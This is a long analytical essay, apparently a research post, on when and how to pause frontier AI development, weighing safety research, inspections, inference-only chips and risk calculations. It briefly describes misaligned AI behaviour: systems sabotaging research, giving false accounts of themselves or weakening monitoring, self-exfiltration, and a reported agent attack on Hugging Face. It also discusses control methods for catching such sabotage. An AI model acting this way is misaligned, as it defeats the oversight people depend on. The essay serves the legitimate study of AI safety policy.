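Publication doesn't remove the overlap between safety and capabilities research. To estimate the effects of its rule, the group assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on them. Since the rule leaves only 5% for direct capabilities work, on that assumption the overlap would double the effective share going to capabilities. This suggests why the group also wants the government to measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares if progress is too fast.

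Publication also weakens the commercial motive for safety research, for the same reason that it weakens the motive to cheat. A company that pays to develop a useful safeguard and then publishes it gives its rivals the safeguard too. That may be good for the world, but few companies would choose to do much of this research, so the minimum has to be compulsory. The group considers an alternative without publication competitive with its own proposal. Auditors would check that the work was about safety and estimate how much any discoveries would improve the company's frontier models. This would let researchers use the real systems, but auditors would have to make the kind of judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

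The other two options affect safety research less directly. Under the third, a company could still train new models but would have to do its AI research with older ones, and auditors would have to recognize when a model was helping with that research. Ideally there would be exceptions for safety work and testing, unless companies could exploit them too easily. Under the fourth, companies would have a reason to use any safeguard that lowered their assessed risk, even an expensive one. The group thinks a good version of this would be ideal, but warns that a monthly limit mostly rewards keeping near-term risk low and may do too little for long-term alignment research. This option would also need competent assessors who could resist pressure from companies.

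### Whether researchers need stronger models

Even a pause with good rules would limit researchers to the models that existed when it began. Belrose objected in 2023 that this would damage alignment research, which in her view depends on trying methods on real systems, seeing what goes wrong, and correcting it. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would leave researchers with a model that she thought developers could already align fairly well, so they would have little left to correct.

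Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and occasional toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led the theoretical work, later said that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected another pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them. She also expected governments to demand approval for safety projects that might advance capabilities, which would slow the research further.

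Elmore stresses that she is not a technical expert, but she suspects that research like MIRI's would go very differently in a university today, since MIRI was a small group that worked in isolation. MIRI's discouragement therefore needn't mean that theory was a dead end. She also asks why researchers would need to understand the largest models when they don't yet understand the smallest, and thinks they could learn a lot from the smaller ones just by having them around long enough. If they exhausted every other approach, she says, an international laboratory like CERN could build a stronger model solely for safety research.

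She is also suspicious of the view that researchers must build powerful models to make them safe, because it suits the companies so well. Building the models brings in billions of dollars, and staff enjoy the work much more than they would enjoy theory that may lead nowhere. That is a reason to examine the view carefully, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

The years before GPT-3 are weak evidence about a pause for another reason. Researchers in 2018 had no capable language models, while researchers in a pause would keep every model that existed when it began and go without only stronger ones, which is a much smaller loss. Few people worked on the problem in the earlier period, and they had little money, so it is unclear how much of the slow progress came from the lack of models and how much from the lack of researchers.

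Belrose and her critics were arguing about a pause at the level of GPT-4, but a pause today would begin with much stronger systems. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned than it was. That is hard to say of current models after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers now have the kind of failure they need to study, in systems that act over long periods and work together. Even Amodei, who agrees with her that researchers could learn little from the 2023 models, expects research on current ones to be very valuable. So her reason for thinking that researchers would run out of things to fix no longer holds.

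Her more general point still holds, because the next generation may fail in ways that the present one doesn't. A participant in the discussion about AGI labs compared research on old models to improving the jet engines of a Boeing 787 with only Second World War propeller planes to test. In their numerical example, a safety method has a 25% chance of not carrying over to the next generation and nobody can check, so research on it loses a quarter of its expected value. If the chance is the same each time and the failures are independent, the method has a 56% chance of still working after two generations and a 32% chance after four.

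Another participant had argued that safety research which needs the newest model probably won't carry over to much stronger ones anyway. They wanted researchers to use a pause to look for training methods that would keep working as systems improved, and considered it essential to test these methods on smaller models. They conceded that researchers might need frontier models if AI did most of the research.

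If methods do decay in this way, work on today's models is most useful for the next advance. That is a better argument for a series of pauses, with new tests after each advance, than for one long pause followed by a return to full speed.

### What can begin on the first day

Some research could start as soon as a pause began. Existing safety teams could keep looking for the causes of known failures in current models if the rules left them some computing power. Theorists need little beyond salaries. Outside researchers could experiment on small models, and could do much of what Eli proposes on models at about the level of GPT-4 if someone paid for the training runs. Preparation would speed up all of this work, but the work could begin without it.

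Companies, however, would need time to redirect their labs to large-scale safety research. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, somebody would also have to choose the auditors, agree on their access and decide which code may stay secret. The group therefore wants the government and companies to test a safety minimum of 5–20% now. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would be good or roughly neutral, but they all support moderate trials.

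They also think that the US government could make companies slow down today "with essentially no further preparation". If they are right, an unprepared pause is possible, at least within one country. But the quickest stop would leave chips idle or serving customers. A quick international stop might be harsher still, because each country might have to switch off most of its advanced chips, and so stop its safety experiments, until inspectors could check what the chips were being used for.

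Work that needs a stronger model can't begin on the first day either, since somebody first has to decide when it is safe to train one. This would be especially hard for an international body. Carlsmith points out that to judge a country's safety case, the body might need to see the country's most valuable algorithms, and the country would expect its rivals to learn them too. Negotiators could work on this problem during a pause, but until they solved it, researchers would be limited to the models they already had.

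## The view that the pause should come late, when AI systems can do the research

People who expect AI systems to do most of the safety research often conclude that the pause should come late, because an early pause leaves researchers with early models to study and work with. Developers would keep building stronger systems until the next step looked too dangerous, then stop and use their existing systems for safety research. Each month of the pause would then produce more research than a month of pause today.

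*Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* proposes pausing when AI makes AI researchers about ten times as productive, and staying at that point for as long as possible. Davidson thinks a pause would plausibly do ten times more good once AI systems can help substantially, and he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He calls these views very tentative. He also thinks a world about to pause would be better than the actual one, so he supports efforts that bring a pause closer.

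### Why the last months might be worth most

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a post by the blogger felipecalerof, bases the argument on "critical windows", ranges of capabilities just short of serious danger in which preparation does the most good. For misalignment, the window might be when researchers can experiment on systems close to the ones they fear and get the most help from AI. A slowdown is useful to the extent that it adds time for productive work inside the window.

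A short early pause delays the window without lengthening it. Suppose developers would otherwise enter the window in January 2028 and leave it in January 2029. A six-month pause now would move both dates to July, so researchers would still get twelve months inside the window. They might get fewer, because of the compute overhang that Alexander described. The pause would also give researchers six more months before the window opens, but on this view those months are worth much less than months inside it.

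The same essay argues for slowing down rather than stopping, because nobody can tell exactly where the window begins and a pause that comes too early prevents people from learning where it is. The best policy might be to slow down on the way into the window, pause there for a while, and then let capabilities grow slowly. Davidson likewise suspects that slowing down is better than a pause that causes the same total delay, because people can fix alignment problems as they arise.

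Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar answer with a model in which the rate of safety progress changes. In his Phase 1, which lasts until developers could first deploy AGI, researchers work without the systems that matter most, so he assumes moderate progress. Phase 2 starts once such a system exists. It opens with a "safety windfall" of some weeks or months, when researchers can probe the real system, study its failures as they slowly raise its capabilities, and use it to speed up their own work. Progress stays fast for about another year, then falls back to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years. After that it becomes very slow, because only fundamental problems remain.

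Bostrom then calculates how long a decision-maker should wait before deploying the system. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause starts at the beginning of Phase 2 and lasts from a few months to a few years. If the decision-maker can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to speed up before the pause, so that the windfall comes sooner.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on his assumptions. He assumes the windfall, so the model can't be evidence that one will occur. He also considers only the interests of people now alive, some of whom would die of other causes during a delay, and this shortens the best pause. The pause in his model comes between having AGI and using it at scale, so a developer that kept building stronger systems internally during that time would only have delayed a release. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

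### Pauses that begin on a test result

Nobody can predict exactly when AI systems will become dangerous, so a late pause needs a trigger other than a date. The usual proposal is a conditional pause, which Karnofsky focused on, triggered by a test result. One contributor to the 2023 debate on pausing suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A company might have to stop once its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. It could continue only after giving enough evidence that the model would not cause the harm in question.

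The contributor compared a conditional pause with an immediate ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under a conditional pause, researchers would have stronger models to work with. They would probably also get more time in total, because clearer evidence of danger would make people willing to pause for longer, though the contributor was very uncertain about this. It would also be easier to agree on a conditional pause, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and a company gives up nothing today by promising to stop later.

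An immediate pause is simpler, so campaigners can explain it in a few words and companies have fewer details to exploit. It also carries less risk that developers fail to stop in time, though the contributor thought a cautious threshold could make that risk tiny.

One critic accepted the case for pausing at the latest moment that was still likely to be safe, but didn't see why that moment had not already come. Another pointed out that governments take years to negotiate treaties, so they would have to start long before any test showed danger. This second critic wanted a pause to begin in two years, but said models might reach the proposed danger thresholds sooner. A pause triggered by such thresholds can therefore come earlier than one with a fixed date.

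Bostrom adds tests to a version of his model in which nobody knows at the start whether the system's risk of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 95% risk fails 19 times in 20, and one with a 20% risk still passes four times in five. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still improve the outcome, because developers can go ahead when a system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing, which a fixed delay doesn't allow. Bostrom warns that this works only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

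### What a late pause needs beforehand

If AI systems will do most of the research, recruiting hundreds of extra human researchers is less important preparation than finding out whether the AI systems do honest and competent research. Developers can best find this out by using the systems for safety work before the pause and comparing the results with those of people they trust.

Someone also has to check what the systems produce. Thousands of copies of a model working day and night could write far more than people can read. A lab would need tools that summarize the results without leaving out what matters, and staff practiced at finding subtle errors.

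When AI systems do the research, computing power takes the place of staff. A lab that has promised all its chips to customers can't run many AI researchers when the pause begins, however good they are, so it would need to reserve some chips in advance.

The trigger for a pause has to allow for the time it takes to stop. If a company needs three months to get from a test result to a halt, it must set the trigger at least three months of progress short of the system it fears. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the timing, counts a pause as too late if it starts after the risk has passed an agreed ceiling.

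A late pause also needs better security, because developers would hold more dangerous models for months. felipecalerof notes that staying longer in a critical window gives thieves more time to steal a model, and could do net harm if nobody uses the time well.

Bostrom's windfall suggests a version of the strong claim about preparation that applies to late pauses. In his model, the first weeks with the new system are the most productive. A lab that spent them reassigning staff could still make the easy discoveries afterwards, but it would need a longer pause. A company that slows down alone while it is still ahead may not have that time. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he thinks any current lead is only a few months. If such a company pauses late, preparation becomes more important, even though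 AI would do most of the research.

### Using systems that nobody yet trusts

This plan is somewhat circular, because developers would pause when they couldn't show that their strongest systems were safe, and then use those systems to show it. A misaligned system could give a false account of itself, leave a flaw in its successor's training method, or weaken the monitoring it was supposed to improve.

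The best answer is that people can use a system without trusting it. Researchers in AI control, the field Redwood Research works in, assume that a system may be misaligned and study how to get useful work from it anyway. They limit what it can access, have people or weaker trusted models review its output, and repeat important experiments themselves. The evidence for safety then comes from these checks rather than from the system's own claims. Kwa's plan for managing a pause follows this approach.

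The chance of catching a system that sabotages its research depends partly on how many findings it would have to sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers can check one in ten of a system's findings and notice 80% of the sabotage in those they check. They then have an 8% chance of catching any one sabotaged finding, and a 98% chance of catching at least one if the system sabotages fifty. They can improve these odds by always checking the findings that matter most, such as a training method for the next model, if they can tell which those are.

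Arguments about how a far stronger system will behave are also much harder to check than experiments, which anyone with enough chips can rerun. The participant who argued for an early pause in the exchange with Davidson expects AI systems to be worst at research that is hard to check. Training depends on huge amounts of data or on fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy and long-term strategy have little of either. A late pause might therefore begin with systems that speed up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people more than the fields that would make AI safe. The systems might even slow those fields down by persuading people of bad ideas.

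Davidson normally expects AI to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. He agreed that AI wouldn't speed up philosophy at all if it couldn't do philosophy properly, but thought that AI systems had been pretty good at it so far. If the participant is right that AI is weak at philosophy, researchers should spend an early pause fixing this, so that the systems used in a later pause can do it well.

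### Whether helpful systems are already dangerous

The late view also requires AI systems to become very useful for safety research before they become too dangerous to use for it. If they become too dangerous first, there is no good time for a late pause.

Kwa listed several ways he could be wrong, including that AI might become seriously dangerous before it sped up research much, though he thought current evidence mostly ruled this out. A commenter considered it the most likely case, arguing that the harmlessness of current models is little evidence that a model able to make alignment research even twice as fast would be harmless. Kwa also allowed that the heads of AI labs might manage safety research well because their experience with capabilities carries over.

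Kwa replied that models were improving faster at research skills, such as software engineering and mathematics, than they were becoming misaligned or capable of covert sabotage. Kwa argued that both misalignment and the ability to sabotage would have to increase sharply for a system that only doubled the speed of research to be seriously dangerous, and that nobody had shown that misalignment predictably gets worse as models become more capable.

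He conceded that there were no good tests of alignment, and that developers might soon build models whose reasoning people can't read. He was also unsure about research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. He would change his mind if research taste stopped improving while misaligned behaviour became more frequent or more serious. Another participant raised a worse possibility, that misalignment comes with the creativity that good research needs.

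This exchange took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By then, according to Amodei, AI systems were already helping to speed up the development of their successors. The strongest models were therefore both useful for research and able to cause real harm, which makes Kwa's trends less reassuring. But the attack was far short of an existential catastrophe, so there may still be a range of capability in which systems are very useful and the remaining danger is manageable.

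The possibility of theft narrows that range because, as Karnofsky points out in *We're Not Ready*, others could improve a stolen model. A developer that wants to stop just before its model becomes dangerous therefore has to stop earlier than tests of the model itself would suggest.

### Whether one pause uses up the next

In her 2026 case for pausing as soon as possible, Grace answers several common reasons for waiting, including the idea that there is a fixed stock of "pausing credit". She argues that a pause now would make another much more likely. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a first one would show them that it isn't. It would also leave in place what is needed to stop again, such as inspectors and legal powers. Grace adds that if pausing is the most important thing people ever do, they should have tried it before everything depends on it.

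Another reason for waiting is that a pause might provoke a backlash if AI then doesn't seem to threaten the world. Bostrom, like Davidson, worries about early pauses that seem pointless. Grace replies that the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, partly because people believe nobody can stop technological progress. She expects that people would become more active against AI if they saw institutions change the course of technology.

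When people object that the models aren't dangerous yet, she answers that some already seem somewhat dangerous and that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are. She thinks people who wait until they are sure will start much too late, because models are improving very fast.

Commenters compared her claim about practice with covid-19. One doubted that the pandemic had left countries better prepared for the next one, given the political fights over the measures against it. Others replied that a pause on AI research would disrupt most people's lives far less than lockdowns did. They also suggested Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that quickly produced and distributed vaccines, as a model for next time. The sceptic answered that a first attempt helps a second only if people think afterwards that it worked and was fair. If so, an early pause would need both a way to stop research and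 a purpose that the public could see it achieve.

The supposedly fixed amount of pause time can also mean different things. One commenter pointed out that people who speak of a limited pause are usually thinking of a developer's lead over rivals who keep going. A company that uses three months of its lead has three months less to use later, and practice at pausing won't restore them. The limit on an international pause is mostly political, so practice could make more difference there. The commenter knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months.

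The value of an early pause depends heavily on how it changes the chance of a late one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early pause produces one unit of benefit and a late one ten, in line with Davidson's ratio, and that without an early pause the late one has a 40% chance of happening. Waiting then has an expected benefit of four units. Pausing early yields one unit plus ten times the new chance of a late pause, so it is better than waiting unless it cuts that chance below 30%. If it raises the chance to 50%, the expected total is six units.

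Another commenter thought an early pause was about equally likely to make a later one more or less likely. If the two effects are equally large, they cancel out on average, leaving the early pause's own small benefit. This leaves out the early pause's downsides, including any part of a lead that it uses up, and those could easily be larger than one unit.

### Why a late pause may be harder to get

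Another advocate of an early pause argues that stopping at human-level AI would be harder than stopping now. AI that could do most human work would be extremely valuable, so companies would lobby harder against a pause. Such AI might also change the economy and society so much that plans made today would no longer work.

A late pause would also be harder to enforce. Systems that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because AI tends to do best at tasks with easily measured results. If one person in a garage with the latest model could do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would find that work much harder to detect.

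The advocate also doubts that a company would use up its lead by pausing at the right moment. Its executives would have to accept a certain loss of profit to avoid a catastrophe that might not happen, while everyone around them had strong reasons to believe it was safe to continue. A commenter under Grace's essay added that AI systems might by then be able to flood the internet with persuasive articles against a pause.

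The advocate concedes that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger might do more to bring about a pause than the money does to prevent one. Recent events partly fit this, since Amodei asked for a slowdown only after progress had sped up and agents had attacked a company. Some of Grace's commenters also took the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model as a sign that the US government could stop domestic development quickly if something frightened it. But those controls restricted finished models, and stopping research inside a company is harder. Another commenter expected an international pause to need several rounds of negotiation and to start two years after the agreement.

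If the world will get only one pause and Davidson's ratio is right, waiting is better as long as the late pause is more than a tenth as likely to happen as the early one. However, the ratio covers only the good that a pause does once it has begun, not the danger of getting to the later starting point. It also assumes that capabilities research stops. A pause that some developers evade would be more dangerous if it came late, because stronger AI would speed up their work too.

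### What would settle the timing

Some of the disagreement would disappear if both sides said who should pause. A company that pauses alone uses up its lead, so it has good reason to wait until AI can help most with the research. Grace's argument about practice applies better to governments that pause together. Someone could consistently advise a company to wait and ask governments for an early pause.

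For an international pause, the participating countries would have to agree on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. Researchers can measure this before any pause by running experiments with automated safety research and by giving similar projects to teams with and without AI systems. The measurements would have to cover work that is hard to check, since a tenfold speedup in writing code wouldn't show a tenfold speedup in understanding the goals of stronger systems.

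They would also have to agree on what counts as too dangerous. An advocate of a late pause can make the position testable by naming in advance the result at which development should stop, with a margin for the time it takes to stop. Someone who wants a pause now could then say whether current models already meet that condition or whether it is too lax. An advocate of waiting who can't name such a result can't know when the wait should end.

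How one pause would affect the next is hardest to know in advance, because nobody has tried it. A small trial would provide some evidence. Bostrom describes a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. He has in mind a late stage when the two countries are equally advanced and neither can risk stopping alone. If they tried a brief version earlier, they would learn whether the inspections work and whether the public thinks the stop was worthwhile, although a failed trial could make the later pause harder to agree on.

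## What a pause does if it produces no safety research

If a pause produces no usable safety research but still leaves people safer, the strong form of the claim is false, however slowly researchers get started. A pause could produce no such research, because the quickest stop in the AI Futures Project's plan would leave no computing power for safety experiments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats this kind of stop separately from a pause in which safety researchers get the computing power freed from capabilities research.

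The most direct benefit of a pause is that nobody builds a stronger system while it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next generation of AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, no matter when developers build it. A five-year pause leaves that chance at 10%, but gives everyone five more years before they face it. Those years matter to people alive today, but much less to someone whose main concern is whether humanity has a long future, because the chance of losing that future is the same. A temporary pause reduces the danger, rather than just postponing it, only if something changes before the pause ends.

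### A worldwide halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a worldwide halt to developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophic risk. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) Reaching that point would take robust solutions to technical problems, some of which nobody has identified yet, and perhaps decades of work. Ending the halt would require safety research, but the halt would keep stronger systems from being a danger in the meantime.

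Barnett and Scher describe three stages. Governments first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control, then begin a short pause of months to years, followed by a long moratorium. The short pause is mainly meant to give governments time to prepare for the moratorium, because the infrastructure it requires "will not be ready immediately". If the United States had a large enough lead, it could stop alone first and negotiate while the lead lasted. Accepting the disadvantage of stopping alone might also persuade other countries that it took the danger seriously.

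They still want governments to prepare beforehand by building what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. One of their roughly 400 research questions is which parts of the Off Switch governments need to develop well in advance and which they could put in place at short notice. That question was still open in 2025, and the answer largely determines how much a sudden pause could achieve.

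An Off Switch could make the next system safer even if alignment research made no progress. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 20%, and that half of this risk comes from cases in which developers see warning signs but carry on because they can't trust their rivals to stop. If governments spend a five-year pause setting up inspections that would prevent half of those catastrophes, the risk falls to 15%.

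Carlsmith suggests other uses for the time, such as preparing society for advanced AI, strengthening the rules of the pause itself, or improving how people make decisions together. He also lists dangers other than misalignment that people could address, including engineered pandemics, AI-powered authoritarianism and mass disruption. Barnett and Scher count slower disruption among the advantages of a halt, but they call a halt an incomplete strategy because it leaves open how development would eventually continue.

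### Chips that can't train new models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to make a pause last about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus magazine. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips only for inference, which means running a finished model. The new chips would run models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires, and manufacturers could also limit them to approved models.

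Producing inference-only chips would take time, so governments would first have to find and register the existing chips and check that nobody was training on them. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, says that a few governments could enforce this because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss.

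*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long an agreed pause can hold, points out that computing power keeps growing during an ordinary pause on training, even when every country complies. A country that later cheats could therefore reach the frozen frontier faster than it could have when the pause began. The plan would remove much of this advantage by phasing out chips that can train AI models. It would also reduce the compute overhang that worried Alexander, since developers would have few suitable chips when the pause ended.

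Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for the plan. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years and about two after ten. A run ten times as large would take fewer than twenty chips after ten years.

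Carlsmith notes that progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that the pause could last a decade or more only if training efficiency improves slowly enough. So the early years of the plan look much more secure than the later ones, unless governments also restrict research on algorithms. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some such restrictions.

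### Whether these benefits also need preparation

A defender of the strong form can reply that inspections and treaties need preparation just as much as safety research does, because nobody can enforce an agreement with tools that don't exist. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic, who want the world to have the option of a collective pause, wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Fithian himself says the verification tools "are still being developed" and will probably take some time to become solid.

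He answers that inspectors only have to catch violations large enough to advance the frontier, which at present means finding a huge data centre that is secretly doing something other than what its owner claims. He adds that chips leave paper trails, since a business that buys $10 million of equipment normally reports it to claim a tax deduction. Clark and Favaro's worry is more serious for chips in military sites or in countries that refuse inspections, and it grows as training gets cheaper.

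Barnett is more cautious about the tools. He says that methods for telling training from inference need to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attempts by states to defeat them. Until then, countries that don't trust each other's monitoring could switch their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. An international pause is possible without good tools, but people would lose the use of existing AI on those chips, and political support might not last long. Developing the tools beforehand would make a pause much less disruptive, which is close to the weak form of the claim, although this preparation is different from alignment research.

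This kind of preparation may also get harder the longer governments wait. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a regime in which the United States and China lead an agreement to limit the scale of training while current, safe AI stays in use. Barnett asks what could make such a regime impossible.

- Chips could spread to so many places that nobody can track them. Barnett thinks governments would find this difficult to reverse, partly because smuggled chips leave no formal records.
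- Better algorithms, or ways to spread one training run across many small sites, could let developers train dangerous models below any limit that inspectors can enforce. Knowledge of better algorithms is almost impossible to take back.
- Someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model. In Barnett's definition, this includes a model that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one.
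- Politics could turn against restraint as society came to depend on AI, companies gained influence, or a war made talks between the United States and China impossible.

The third possibility matters most for when to pause. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch small clusters as well as the largest data centres, which makes a late pause harder to enforce.

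Barnett also argues that nobody would recognize the point of no return in time, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He wants governments to take early steps that don't require a halt today: tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, funding work on monitoring, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and starting to share information with rivals.

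A pause could itself prevent some of these losses. While everyone complied, nobody would train a more dangerous model, and algorithms would improve more slowly. But chips would continue to spread unless the agreement covered their production and sale. So an unprepared pause could make later preparation possible by preserving options, even if governments spent its first year learning how to inspect a data centre. Barnett's case for preparing now is good, but it doesn't support delaying a pause until preparation is complete, because a pause would stop the development that causes several of the changes he fears.

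### What continues during a pause

A pause leaves existing systems in use, and some of them can already do harm. Holliday told Nautilus that people have directly attributed some recent cyberattacks to AI and suspect it in others. Criminals can also get better at using existing models. Stopping the production of training chips wouldn't fully freeze capabilities, because some models do better when they run for longer, and factories would keep making chips to run them.

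Barnett would allow unrestricted use of existing systems on the assumption that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. That assumption may already be doubtful by his own definition, since Amodei reports that AI systems are helping to build their successors. If it is false, inspectors would have to monitor how people use the models as well as who trains new ones, and they have even less experience of monitoring use.

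A pause also delays the benefits of stronger AI, though the short-term loss may be small. Analysts expected current models to stay available to customers during a pause, and one at the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted no material slowdown in growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). That prediction was about the AI business, so we can infer little from it about medical discoveries that people might miss over ten years.

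The blogger Beren thinks a well-designed pause could even speed up some of those discoveries. He argues that governments need to stop only a narrow range of work, chiefly AI that improves AI. Companies could then move money and computing power from this work to specialist systems for biology or materials science. He guesses that a frontier-sized budget devoted entirely to biology could make a model 10 to 100 times more capable in that field. He concedes that such a pause would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to examine the data used in each large training run and companies would argue about borderline cases.

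A ban on training chips avoids most of those arguments, but it would also prevent companies from training Beren's specialist systems at large scale. A pause that is easier to enforce is likely to stop more useful work. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by the ban's proponents, suggests a partial remedy in the form of "scientific preserves" under international control for chips that can train models.

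### How fast the risk has to fall

Because waiting also does harm, a large danger from AI isn't enough by itself to justify it. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's.

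If superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it gives people an expected 1,400 × (1 − *x*) years. This is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The limit is high because the assumed gain is large. If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Once Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough. If it falls very slowly, people keep dying while the launch gets hardly any safer, so it is usually better to go ahead. The longest waits make sense in between, when the risk falls fairly slowly but still fast enough to justify the delay. If the risk is extremely high and doesn't fall at all, the best choice is never to launch.

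In Bostrom's basic model, a temporary pause is of no use if nothing lowers the risk during it, because people would face the same gamble afterwards. They should take that gamble now or never, depending on whether it is worth taking. Bostrom mentions other precautions besides alignment research, so better security or a working agreement between rivals would also count as lowering the risk.

Carlsmith's break-even figures show how much these precautions would have to lower the risk of human extinction to justify a delay. He uses a yearly death rate of 0.75%, or about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. If safe superintelligence would have prevented all of them, a year's delay means 60 million more deaths. Lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.75 points. If the superintelligence might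 have killed those 60 million people anyway, the threshold is a little lower, at about 0.6 points for a starting risk of 20%.

For civilization as a whole, his figure for background risk is 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, the threshold is only about 0.1 percentage points.

In the inspections example, the risk fell from 20% to 15% over five years, or one percentage point a year. That reduction would justify the delay on either calculation, even with no alignment research. If the inspections lowered the risk by only one point over the whole five years, the delay would still be worthwhile for humanity's future but not for people now alive. Nobody has measured how much inspections would lower the risk, so these figures show only how small a reduction would be enough.

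Much therefore depends on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but Carlsmith calls ignoring them in this context a "morally glaring omission". Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%, which assumes people have 40 years left to live, is much too high. At that rate, a year's delay would have to lower a starting risk of 20% by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. He also doubts that Bostrom has captured what people now alive want. On Bostrom's figures, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but most aren't, and it isn't clear that they are mistaken.

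Carlsmith also criticizes people who want a pause to continue whenever any risk remains, or until someone has a formal proof of safety. If other existential risks total 0.1% a year, they add up to about three percentage points over a thirty-year halt. MIRI's conditions for lifting its proposed halt could easily take that long to meet, so the halt would have to lower AI risk by more than three points to be worthwhile on this measure. A reduction that large is plausible to MIRI's researchers, who think continuing would probably cause extinction, but not to someone who puts AI risk at 2%.

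The background risk may not stay constant either. Carlsmith thinks the danger of a biological catastrophe could rise as AI makes the necessary skills more widely available, which would make each further year of waiting riskier. But people could also use existing AI to improve medicine and defences against disease, which would reduce that risk.

### Which pauses still depend on research

The claim that a pause helps only if safety work was prepared beforehand is closest to true for a pause of a few weeks or months. Governments can't negotiate a treaty or build an inspection system in that time, and a company that pauses alone has no reason to try, so without safety research the pause does little except delay AI development. But by Carlsmith's figures, a six-week pause would need to lower the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile for civilization, or 0.09 for people now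 alive. Fixing one serious security flaw might lower it that much.

An international pause of several years could probably help even if no safety work was prepared beforehand. Governments would have time to learn how to check on each other, and Carlsmith thinks they could reliably hold back dangerous systems for those few years. They would gain more if the monitoring tools were ready at the start, but they could begin with harsher measures and relax them as the tools improved. An agreement that collapsed in its first year because nobody could check compliance might achieve nothing, so the claim that preparation is necessary remains plausible for pauses that are meant to last years but have no means of enforcement.

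Over ten years or more, a pause without safety research becomes hard to sustain, because training gets cheaper and inspectors have to find smaller and smaller violations. It also becomes hard to end, because nobody can meet a condition like MIRI's for lifting it. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that enforcement would be too imperfect to prevent it forever anyway. If he is right, a long pause eventually needs safety research, but researchers would have years after the pause began to start it.

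## A model of when preparation decides the value of a pause

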